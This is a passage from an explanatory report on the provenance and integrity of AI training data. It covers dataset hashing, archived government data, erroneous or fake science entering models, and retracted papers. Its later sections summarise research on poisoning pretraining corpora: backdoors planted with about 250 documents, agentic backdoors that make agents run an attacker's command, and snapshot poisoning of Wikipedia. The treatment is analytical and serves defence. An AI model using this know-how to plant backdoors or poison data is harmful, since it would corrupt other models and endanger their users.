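One developer trains on Copy A and another on Copy B. Both cite the same agency, address and identifier, so their citations don't show that the files differ. If the agency had also changed 9310 to 9130, the two models could learn different totals from what looks like a single source. If a developer has both copies, a deduplication program could treat them as near-identical and keep one by a rule unrelated to which is right. Looking up the official file when a user asks a question avoids stale numbers, but it would return Copy B and apply a 2025 label to records from years earlier.

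A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from every byte of a file, makes the difference detectable. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the second developer calculates e95d…b362 and a 2024 record lists 7c1e…04ab, the file has changed since then.

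The hash does not show what changed. Renaming a column, replacing every number, and saving the file with different line breaks all produce a hash unrelated to the old one, so finding the edit also requires the old copy of the file. The old hash must also be stored where the file's editor can't change it. If the agency posts it beside the table, whoever edits the table can replace the hash too. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) finds a similar problem on Data.gov, where catalogue entries include a hash but no earlier hashes, so users can check only that their file matches what the agency provides now.

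A signed manifest deals with the swapped hash. In December 2024, an archive downloads Copy A and writes a manifest, a text file with one line for each file and its hash:

`7c1e…04ab  visits.csv`

The archive then uses a private key, a secret number, to calculate a signature from the manifest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later replaces Copy A with Copy B, the file no longer matches its line in the manifest. If they also update that line, the manifest no longer matches the signature, and they can't make a new signature without the private key.

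The signature therefore ties the file to whoever holds the key, which is the agency only if the agency did the signing. An archive could alter the table before signing it, and the date is only the archive's claim unless an independent timestamping service has confirmed it. Users have to trust the archive on both points, though fraud or accident is much less likely if several archives have the same hash for the file.

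A figure that was already wrong when the agency published it passes every check, and so does an abandoned dataset. The fake housing complaints would pass too. *A 'shadow CDC' is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* reports an audit, which Freilich co-wrote, of 38 CDC datasets whose routine updates the agency had paused since at least spring 2025. Their hashes would match because nobody is updating them.

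### The Harvard copy of Data.gov

Harvard's Library Innovation Lab began copying 311,000 Data.gov datasets on 19 November 2024, two months before the change of administration. It opened the 16-terabyte archive to the public on 6 February 2025, according to the lab's *Announcing the Data.gov Archive* (2025). The lab has also released the software so that other institutions can build similar archives.

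Each dataset is a zip file in BagIt, a packaging format that the Library of Congress established. The Library Innovation Lab lists what goes into a package:

- the data files themselves
- Data.gov's description of the dataset at the time
- the technical messages that the lab's software exchanged with the server when it fetched the files
- manifests of SHA-256 hashes, and signatures

The file name ends in a version number, which goes up each time the lab downloads the dataset again. A researcher can therefore compare version 1 of a table with a later one, which is not possible with the official catalogue.

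Molly Hardy, who leads the project, compares the signature to a wax seal on an envelope. In *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance*, Hardy argues that forging a government record was nearly impossible in the days of paper because too many legitimate copies existed. A digital file passes from the agency to whoever copies it, and then to whoever serves it to the public, and users need a reason to trust each of them. The lab's signatures let users check that a file is unchanged since the lab copied it. The server messages are useful evidence about the earlier transfer from the agency to the lab, but the lab recorded them itself.

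The archive has gaps, even though the launch announcement called it complete. The lab's software collected only files that Data.gov linked to directly, so it missed data that had to be downloaded from a separate web page. Many of the links in the November 2024 catalogue were already dead. Data.gov also lists only some of the government's datasets. Marcum thinks agencies probably hold about ten times the roughly 500,000 that it listed in May 2026.

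The first round of collection ran intermittently until 6 February 2025, after the takedowns and the earliest edits, so version 1 of a health dataset may already be the edited version. Anyone using it as the "before" copy should check the collection date in the package.

Other archives provide some of the missing data. The US foreign aid agency's Development Data Library was open to the public on 16 January 2025 and behind a sign-in page by 1 February. Its data is now available from DataLumos, an archive at the University of Michigan.

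### Official records of changes in 2026

The Congressional Research Service found that the open data law governing Data.gov doesn't explicitly require agencies to keep earlier versions of a dataset, and that the budget office's January 2025 guidance on the law doesn't add such a requirement. An older statute does require "adequate notice" when an agency substantially modifies a significant information product. Specific guidance on that duty appears to be limited to a 2005 memo, and it is far from obvious that renaming a column would count as a substantial change.

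Some agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the satellite service of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), keep public lists of what they have discontinued. These lists are useful, but they don't cover tables that were edited and are still published. Agencies typically have no legal duty to give notice when they change or remove data from satellites and other sensors.

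In January 2026, Data.gov began testing a slightly improved catalogue. It gives more information on when each dataset's metadata was recorded, but still doesn't keep a history of what each file contained. It also counts the datasets inside a collection separately, which presumably explains part of the rise from about 364,000 entries in December 2025 to over 500,000 by May 2026. This change makes the total more accurate but comparisons with 2025 nearly useless.

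The monthly reports on Data.gov don't provide that history either. By 4 February 2026, six organisations no longer appeared in them, including the Geological Survey, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Congressional Research Service could not determine why, or whether the data was still available elsewhere. An agency's total would also stay the same if it replaced some datasets with an equal number of others. In March, the service gave Congress options that included requiring agencies to keep every version of a public dataset accessible until its legal retention period ends. Freilich and Kesselheim want agencies to track all versions internally, showing what changed, when and why, according to PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms*.

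In the meantime, outsiders are compiling the missing change logs. The Library Innovation Lab's *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) introduces Binoc, a program that compares saved copies of a dataset and lists added or deleted files, changed rows and altered columns in readable form. For the clinic table, it could report that "gender" became "sex" and that the rows stayed the same. A developer could run it on two crawls before choosing which copy to train on. Binoc is still in development, and it can't show why the agency made an edit or detect edits made before anyone saved a copy.

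## False science that entered models through open papers

A hash can show that a research paper hasn't changed since its authors posted it, but not that the paper was correct. Developers like academic papers as training text because they are detailed, carefully written and, in open repositories, free to download. Errors in the papers enter the training corpus too. One such error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", is so odd that researchers could trace it from scanned 1950s pages to the output of several language models.

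### A phrase from two columns

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute the phrase to two unrelated mistakes. The first happened when two articles from the journal Bacteriological Reviews were digitised, and the process joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the other. The second was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common way of making images of very small things. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and in 2017 and 2019 two Iranian papers used the incorrect phrase in English captions and abstracts.

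Nobody seems to have objected until November 2022, when a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The chemist posted a comment on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates scientific fraud. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more examples, mostly with authors from Iran. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* adds that the wastewater paper matched an advertisement on Telegram offering authorship for sale. The match suggests the paper came from a paper mill, a business that produces papers and sells places on the author list.

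Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, for several reasons besides the phrase. MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the translation theory. Elsevier at first defended a third paper because its editor took the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

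Magazinov suspected that a language model had learned the phrase from a bad scan and then reproduced it for people using the model to write papers. Snoswell and his colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested the first half of this theory. They gave models snippets of the 1950s articles and checked whether each model continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. The phrase also appeared in output from the later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

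The researchers then compared what was known about each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens, according to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

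The test is good evidence that the phrase was in GPT-3's training data, since the model would be unlikely to produce it so consistently otherwise. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is more circumstantial. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections of books whose contents it has not published. GPT-2 and BERT had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, so they might have failed to memorise the phrase even if they were trained on it. GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the two Iranian papers as well as from the scans.

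The second half of Magazinov's theory is harder to establish. The papers of 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, so a chatbot can't have put the phrase in them. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which would be expected if authors were using language models, but a paper mill that recycled its own text would produce the same pattern. Twenty-two papers are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

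### A disease invented to test chatbots

Bixonimania is a fake skin condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team to show how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Because she wanted to influence those answers, the experiment is closer to data poisoning than the accidental scanning error is, though her purpose was educational.

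| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania, on Medium |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint, on detecting the disease with machine learning |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe or suggest the disease |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint, an invented clinical trial |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that article |
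| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The repository withdraws the second preprint |

A preprint is a paper posted publicly before any peer review. Both of these appeared on Preprints.org, a free repository that the publisher MDPI supports. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), is structured like a medical trial, with an exposure group, a control group and a result significant at p < 0.001, but it describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which range from green to red. The reference list includes two articles from 2023 with bixonimania in the title, although Osmanovic Thunström's team did not publish the name until 2024.

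Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers were responses to questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't name it.

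A chatbot can get a false paper through training or through live web search, which fetches the paper when a user asks a question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The answers from April 2024 almost certainly came from live search, because developers take months to assemble a corpus, train a model and release it, and the oldest blog post had been online for less than seven weeks. Gemini's explanation also can't have been a guess from the name, which contains no hint of blue light.

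In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström mostly emphasized Common Crawl and training, and mentioned live internet access only in passing. She did not describe any test to separate the two. In a typical conversation, she said, she described pink eyelids and the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

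By 2025 developers had had time to train on the preprints, so answers from that year could have come from either training or web search. Users can't easily tell which, because chatbots search the web for only some questions and, as Columbia Journalism Review points out, the companies do not disclose what triggers a search. A cleaner test would put the question to an open-weight model with no internet connection and with training data from after May 2024. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after the *Nature* article, as one would expect if they were finding the press coverage by search, but the developers could also have stepped in.

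People also believed bixonimania was real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes and cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Their article appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which made the disease look better established to any system that processed it. The journal retracted the article on the grounds that three references were irrelevant, including one to "a fictitious disease" (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, *Retraction*, 2026). The three researchers disagreed with the decision.

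### Retracted papers in a training corpus

Journals have retracted tens of thousands of papers. A retraction is a public statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The journal publishes a notice and normally marks its own copy as retracted, but it can't mark the copies in university repositories, on authors' websites or in web crawls. The notice is often a separate document, so a training corpus can include the paper without it.

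*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) measured how many retracted papers were in peS2o, an open corpus of academic papers that the Allen Institute for AI built for training language models. The study searched the corpus for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimated that it contained about 12,229 of them. It contained nearly half of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79% of the retracted papers in a checked sample, the corpus had no mention of the retraction. The matching method failed its first check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but a larger check found 145 of 150 correct.

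Not all of the 12,229 papers are false. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, missing ethical approval or manipulated peer review, and the findings of those papers may be sound. But nothing in the corpus helps a model trained on it distinguish these findings from fabricated ones.

The missing information is available for free in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, which correctly flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that the same study looked up. A developer who matched a corpus against this catalogue before training could drop or label most of the retracted papers, but later work that depends on them would remain. Of the 397 papers, 212 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. The study could not count such citations within peS2o because the corpus has lost almost all of its reference lists. That loss also removes one clue to how much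 a paper relies on retracted research.

### What models do with retracted papers

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models without web access to find out what models retain from training alone. Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles, chosen because they drew a lot of attention on social media, and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%.

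The models had learned something about which articles were retracted, because they rarely labelled a sound article as retracted, and all three identified the same 14 retracted articles, where chance would have produced about one at most. But the reasons they gave were often wrong, and when they answered no, the reason was often that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. They may therefore have been checking the abstract instead of recalling what they had learned, and a differently worded question might elicit more of it.

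Recognizing retracted papers by their author's reputation causes other errors. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, and papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other researchers' papers, apparently because of his reputation.

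Web access solves the problem only some of the time, even though a journal's own page normally carries the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers, a summary, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, did not answer all five correctly for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases, which miss recent retractions. The sample is small, and the marking was strict enough that a tool got no credit for calling a retracted study "heavily criticized".

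Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, found that ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers. This high count needs careful interpretation because they wrote each question from a retracted paper's conclusion and asked which study reached it, so the ideal answer would name that paper and add a warning. More worryingly, ChatGPT left out the warning in a little over a third of the 74 answers. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers.

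### Mass-produced papers from a public health survey

Some bad papers are hard to catch because nobody retracts them and their data is genuine. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews with physical examinations and blood tests, and anyone can download the results. An author can test its hundreds of variables against almost any disease until one looks significant. At the usual threshold of 5%, twenty comparisons between unrelated variables produce one false finding on average.

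In a 2025 study in *PLOS Biology*, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues counted 341 formulaic papers of this kind, spread over many journals. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 up to early October. The researchers re-examined 28 that linked a single factor to depression, and only 13 of the links remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They suspect that paper mills and AI writing tools are driving the growth.

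These papers differ from edited federal datasets because they can draw false conclusions from accurate government data. A developer who removes every retracted paper would still keep most of these papers. A model trained on those that remain could learn the same weak claim from several papers that used the same survey, and the repetition would look like independent confirmation.

### Checks by repositories and outsiders

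Preprints.org posted the second bixonimania preprint two days after submission and withdrew it 23 months later, three days after *Nature* exposed the hoax. The page for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, now has "Withdrawn" in front of the title and a statement that the content is fabricated. These labels help new visitors and search systems, but the preprint's open licence allowed anyone to copy and redistribute it before the withdrawal, and those copies are not labelled.

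Labels in titles seem to work when they are included with the text. Thelwall's comparison set of supposedly valid articles accidentally included three retracted ones whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the three models received the full text, they gave the right answer in eight of nine cases. This is weak evidence because there were only nine answers and the models only had to read the word. But a warning in the title is more likely to survive copying and filtering than a separate notice or a field in a catalogue.

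The Problematic Paper Screener, a tool by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million articles every week for phrases that suggest fraud or careless use of AI. Its list now includes "vegetative electron microscopy". Retraction Watch reports that the tool had flagged 78 papers, for various reasons, in the journal that published the wastewater study. It can find only phrases that somebody has already spotted, so it would have missed bixonimania. Developers could filter their training data for such phrases, but Snoswell and colleagues warn that a simple filter would also remove articles explaining that "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense.

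This checking depends on open publication. Magazinov could find more examples because the papers were searchable, and others could check his theory against the 1959 article, which is online. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* could count retracted papers in peS2o because the corpus is public. The Queensland team could only infer the source from GPT-3's behaviour, because that model's corpus is closed.

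Repositories can also publish the reasons for their corrections. The preprint repository arXiv lets authors explain why they withdrew a paper, and researchers collected these explanations into a dataset called WithdrarXiv. Its largest category, critical errors in the manuscript, has 6,018 papers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used a selection of these papers to test whether language models can find such errors. The selection left out papers whose faults a reader could not detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data.

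## Poisoned medical text in a public training corpus

Nobody knows how many copies of "vegetative electron microscopy" GPT-3 was trained on before it learned the phrase, but a team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, has measured something similar for medical misinformation. Alber, Yang and colleagues put known amounts of false medical text into a training corpus, trained models on it and examined the models' output. *Nature Medicine* published their study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in January 2025. Nine months later, a larger experiment found that some kinds of tampering require the same small number of documents regardless of the corpus's size.

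### False articles in The Pile

The corpus was The Pile, the open collection that went offline after the dispute over pirated books. Alber and colleagues replaced some of the text in their own copy with false articles written by a language model. One example, according to NYU Langone, was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. They then trained small models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, on the altered copy.

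The smallest dose of poisoned text was 0.001% of the training tokens, all of it about vaccines. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, that is 1 million, or about 2,000 short articles. Clinicians marked answers that could harm a patient, without knowing whether they came from a poisoned or a clean model. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The prompts were adversarial, so ordinary questions from patients might produce fewer harmful answers. The increase is small for any one user, but it could add up across the many questions that a health chatbot answers.

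The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard medical tests, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing exams. Few of these questions touch on the poisoned topic, and a model can pick the right option about a heart murmur and still write something false when a parent asks about a vaccine. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, whose clean and poisoned versions scored nearly the same on three standard medical tests. That model was poisoned during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

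### Which parts of the corpus outsiders could change

Because The Pile was public, Alber and colleagues could also trace the sources of its medical text. They searched it for 60 medical topics and found about 14 million mentions. About a quarter of these were in parts of the corpus that anyone could add to without a check, and most of that quarter came from a web crawl. The rest were in parts with some human moderation.

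Much of the moderated medical text came from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, and from its companion archive of full articles. For a paper to appear in PubMed, a journal has to accept it and the library has to accept the journal. That protects PubMed fairly well against a sudden flood of false articles. But even curated sources like this are not immune to misinformation, as the technology news site TechSpot notes in its account of the study. PubMed still lists decades-old papers in favour of lobotomy, for example, and the bixonimania citation got past the reviewers of a medical journal.

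TechSpot reports that the researchers also acknowledge "incidental" poisoning by health misinformation already widespread online. Training works the same way on a false article whether its writer meant to attack a model or sincerely believed the article. The experiment is therefore evidence about incidental poisoning as well as deliberate attacks.

### Checking answers against a medical database

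Instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers) and more careful prompts both failed to repair the poisoned models, according to TechSpot. Alber and colleagues had more success with a program that checks the model's finished answers. It picks out medical terms and looks them up in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". It flags any answer that links two terms in a way the graph doesn't support.

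The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful passages that the screen catches, with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is 0.857 × 0.919 / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857), or about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. That proportion would probably be higher in ordinary use, because harmful statements would make up less of the text than they did in the test.

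The screen works with any model and runs on consumer hardware, so a hospital could use it without knowing anything about the training corpus. But it depends on the graph, which may not yet include a treatment approved last month. It also misses answers that leave out a vital warning, because they contain no false link to flag.

### The same 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a larger experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, to find out whether poisoning a bigger model takes more poisoned documents. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and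 also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

The documents were used to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. To detect the gibberish, the researchers measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

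The surprise is easiest to see in the arithmetic. If a corpus of D tokens contains n poisoned documents with an average length of t tokens, the poisoned share p is

p = n × t / D

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens. If an attack needed a fixed share p of the corpus, the number of documents required would be n = p × D / t, where D is the corpus size in tokens and t is the average number of tokens per poisoned document. That number would grow in proportion to D. The third column below shows how many documents a constant 0.0035% would require, and the fourth shows the share that 250 documents actually made up.

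| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents at a constant 0.0035% | Actual share of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 830 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 2,900 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 5,400 | 0.00016% |

Earlier research typically let the attacker control 0.1% of the corpus, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, poisoning a constant 0.0035% would take more than 300,000 documents. If the number of documents needed stays constant instead, 250 would still be enough, but nobody has tested this on a corpus close to that size.

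Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They suggest that bigger models see more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learn more from each example, and that these two effects roughly cancel out.

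### Whether the constant number applies to medical lies

Even if the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays the same as the corpus grows, the number needed for vaccine misinformation may not. A backdoor's trigger is so rare that the rest of the corpus hardly ever contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas a web corpus is full of accurate text about vaccines, and a bigger corpus has more of it. Alber and colleagues reported the amount of poisoned text as a share of the corpus, but their experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of articles determines the effect. Poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens might take 40,000 of their articles, enough to reach 0.001% of the corpus, or the original 2,000 might be enough.

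The share of poisoned text clearly matters for some kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text after training on a partly corrupted corpus. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, the same 250 documents do less damage as the corpus grows. Halder and colleagues used much larger shares of poison than a realistic attacker could manage, and they measured general quality. Medical misinformation probably falls somewhere between general corruption and a backdoor. An experiment that held the number of false articles constant while the corpus grew would help to show where.

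The October 2025 result has two other important limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small next to current commercial models, and the planted behaviour, writing gibberish, was harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as getting around a model's safety training, which earlier research had found harder to plant.

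### Whether later training removes the effect

Developers first give a model a long round of training on a corpus, known as pretraining. Before release, they train it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive this kind of later training. More training on clean web text also weakened them, though slowly.

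The 2026 follow-ups differ on how well later clean training removes the effects of poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests, and clean preference training then switched it off. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning on conversations, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million or more kept under 15%.

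Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a much more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor in agents, which are models that can carry out actions on a computer, to make them run an attacker's command. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, and three stages of clean training followed. With one kind of trigger, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With another kind, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so on only 10.5% of prompts. Ordinary capability tests again did not detect the tampering.

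A dose of 0.1% is large. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues reliably made models produce gibberish with roughly the same amount of text, so the more harmful behaviour does seem to need more poison. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same number of tokens, so they didn't test whether a constant number of documents works as the corpus grows.

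These studies planted different behaviours at different stages, so their results can all be right. Preference training for harmlessness directly discourages harmful answers, but nothing in the agents' later training discouraged the planted command. It is less clear why bigger models lost more of a preference between companies. None of the 2026 experiments used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones. For now, developers can't count on later training to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus, and instruction tuning did not undo them in the medical models.

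### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Well before these experiments, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described a weakness in public sources such as Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Volunteers usually undo a bad edit quickly, but many developers train on snapshots, complete copies that the site publishes on a schedule. If a snapshot is taken before the edit is undone, the bad text stays in that copy permanently. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common open corpus. This estimate is an upper limit and doesn't describe an actual attack.

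The 2023 work also dealt with datasets made up of web addresses. The compiler checks the content at each address when making the list, but developers download the content later, when the address may belong to someone else. Government portals have a similar structure, so a stranger who took over the abandoned address behind one of data.gov.uk's dead links could serve a different file under an official listing. By removing those links, the portal's team probably removed some opportunities for tampering as well as saving users' time.

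### What a publisher can do

The four defences available to a publisher are moderated deposit, delayed snapshots, published hashes and quick correction. Each works at a different stage, so using only one leaves obvious gaps.

Under moderated deposit, somebody checks new material before it appears. This helps even if the moderators miss some false documents. If an attack needs 250 documents and the moderators stop 99 out of every 100 false ones, the attacker has to submit 25,000, and a repository would probably notice that many. Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic about automatic filters, which they think would need to catch nearly everything because so little poison is enough. That is a fair worry for a developer filtering the whole web, where 25,000 pages wouldn't stand out. A university repository that receives 40 papers a day can spot an attack much more easily, but somebody has to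 read the papers, or ones like the bixonimania trial will get through.

Moderation should also cover comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders post under web pages could end up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of test comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates give about 0.13% of crawled documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus they used for comparison. Public bodies that invite comments, for instance on planning applications, can hold them for review or load them separately from the page. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements stay out of training corpora because their content isn't in the text that crawlers extract. Comments loaded the same way would probably stay out too.

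A delayed snapshot includes only text that has stood unchallenged for some time. Suppose that an online encyclopedia gets 100 bad edits in a day, and its volunteers undo 90 within an hour and nine more within 24 hours. A snapshot of the live pages could at worst include all 100. If the site leaves out any edit less than a day old, only one gets in. The delay does little harm to a reference work, but a publisher of drug safety notices would have to let its own urgent corrections through at once. The delay also doesn't keep bad edits from crawlers, which copy whatever is on the live page when they visit.

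Published hashes let a developer confirm that a downloaded file is the one the publisher approved. The lists of web addresses had no such check. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) includes hashes of data snapshots among the few things that users of a fully open model can verify. But the developer has to check the hashes, and a program that collects billions of pages normally has no published hashes to compare the pages with.

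Correcting a page quickly helps most with systems that look it up when a user asks a question, because they get the corrected text immediately. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for medical tools that retrieve documents, malicious text in the retrieved material is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Later crawls also pick up the correction but, like a withdrawal, it doesn't reach existing copies or models already trained on the error. A publisher can at least announce which versions contained the false text and when, so that developers can search their corpora for them before the next training run.

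Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. That advantage exists only if someone inspects them, and Zingg and colleagues think training corpora are too large to examine in enough depth. Publishers can't protect a model from false medical text on other people's websites, but they can help by keeping their own collections small enough to check and well enough documented that developers can give them more weight than anonymous web pages.

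It is also unclear who should make them do any of this. In October 2025, Sackley complained in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that Britain had no standard for a trusted training dataset and no single body responsible for the integrity of training data. The guidelines the British government issued three months later don't set such a standard or put anyone in charge.

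## Census tables and official statistics that models have memorised

Standard medical tests missed the poisoned vaccine text because few of their questions touched on it. A test can also mislead when the training corpus contains its answers. This test contamination is common with public data because researchers often build tests from tables that anyone can download. One of the most popular is the Adult dataset, drawn from the US Census Bureau's 1994 data. Each row gives details about one person, such as age, education, occupation and working hours, and the last column records whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For decades, researchers have hidden that column in some rows and measured how well a program predicts it from the other columns.

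Hiding a column of a table worked well while programs learned only from the rows that researchers gave them. A language model may already have been trained on the whole table, including the hidden column.

### One census row, four tests

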